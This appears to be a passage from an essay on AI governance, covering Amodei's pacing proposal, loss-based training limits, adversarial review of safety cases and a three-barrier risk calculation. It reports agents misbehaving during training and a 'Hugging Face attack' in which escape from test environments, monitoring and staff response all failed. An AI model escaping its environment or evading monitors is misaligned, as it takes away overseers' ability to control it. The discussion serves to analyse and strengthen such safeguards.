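Dario Amodei's proposal is more modest. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Outside evaluators would address a weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because somebody with access to the training records and no product to deliver might have taken the agents' messages more seriously. But one company can't pace the industry, and Anthropic hasn't promised to slow down alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic stated in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

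Jakub Pachocki's common limits on loss would at least give companies something to measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural quantity to build limits around. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute. If companies agreed to cap the compute they use, and one of them then found a method that got the same result with a tenth as much, it could train a far more capable model without breaking the agreement. A limit on loss would still stop the company, however it made the improvement.

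But a limit on loss alone would have barely slowed OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came mostly from post-training. Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements. The developers would also have to choose the limit without knowing where the danger starts. If the first dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.72 and they stopped at 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to begin, they would stop too late.

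The limit gives developers time to prepare, and they could pass it once they had a good enough way to monitor models. But they would test the new monitor on models below the limit and then rely on it for models above, so they would still have to extrapolate.

OpenAI also wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time a model is first used. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and this practice would bring in critics whose job is to find flaws in it. OpenAI has also suggested preparing safety cases before frontier training begins. That timing makes sense, because agents were already misbehaving during training in the months before the Hugging Face attack. But it makes the case harder to write, because there is no model to test yet. The developer has to argue from forecasts, earlier models and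 the strength of the barriers around the new one.

A hypothetical safety case relies on three barriers. An agent escapes its test environment in one run in a hundred, the monitors miss one escape in a hundred, and staff fail to stop one detected or suspected attack in a hundred. If the barriers fail independently, the developer can claim a risk of one in a million. But if there is a one in ten chance that they aren't independent, perhaps because the same fault disables all of them, and the risk in that case is one in a hundred, the formula of Ord and colleagues gives a total risk of about one in a thousand. All three kinds of barrier failed in the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer would contribute more by asking whether the barriers could fail together than by checking each percentage to another decimal place.

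People who think no special restraint is needed can point to predicted disasters that never happened. Alexander disagrees with them but gives their best example, the fear of overpopulation, which led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. Waiting for firmer evidence would have prevented those sterilisations. As a counterexample, he notes that in early 2020 experts and newspapers called a COVID pandemic speculative although the virus had already escaped containment.

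A second argument against a brake is that developers learn about safety by building and using systems, so a halt would stop the learning too. This argument has some force against a ban lasting decades, but much less against a limit at a particular loss, because developers could go on studying, attacking and using every model within the limit. They would lose some of the benefits of the next model while the limit lasted. If the limit proved too cautious, they could relax it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns a mistake that nobody could undo.
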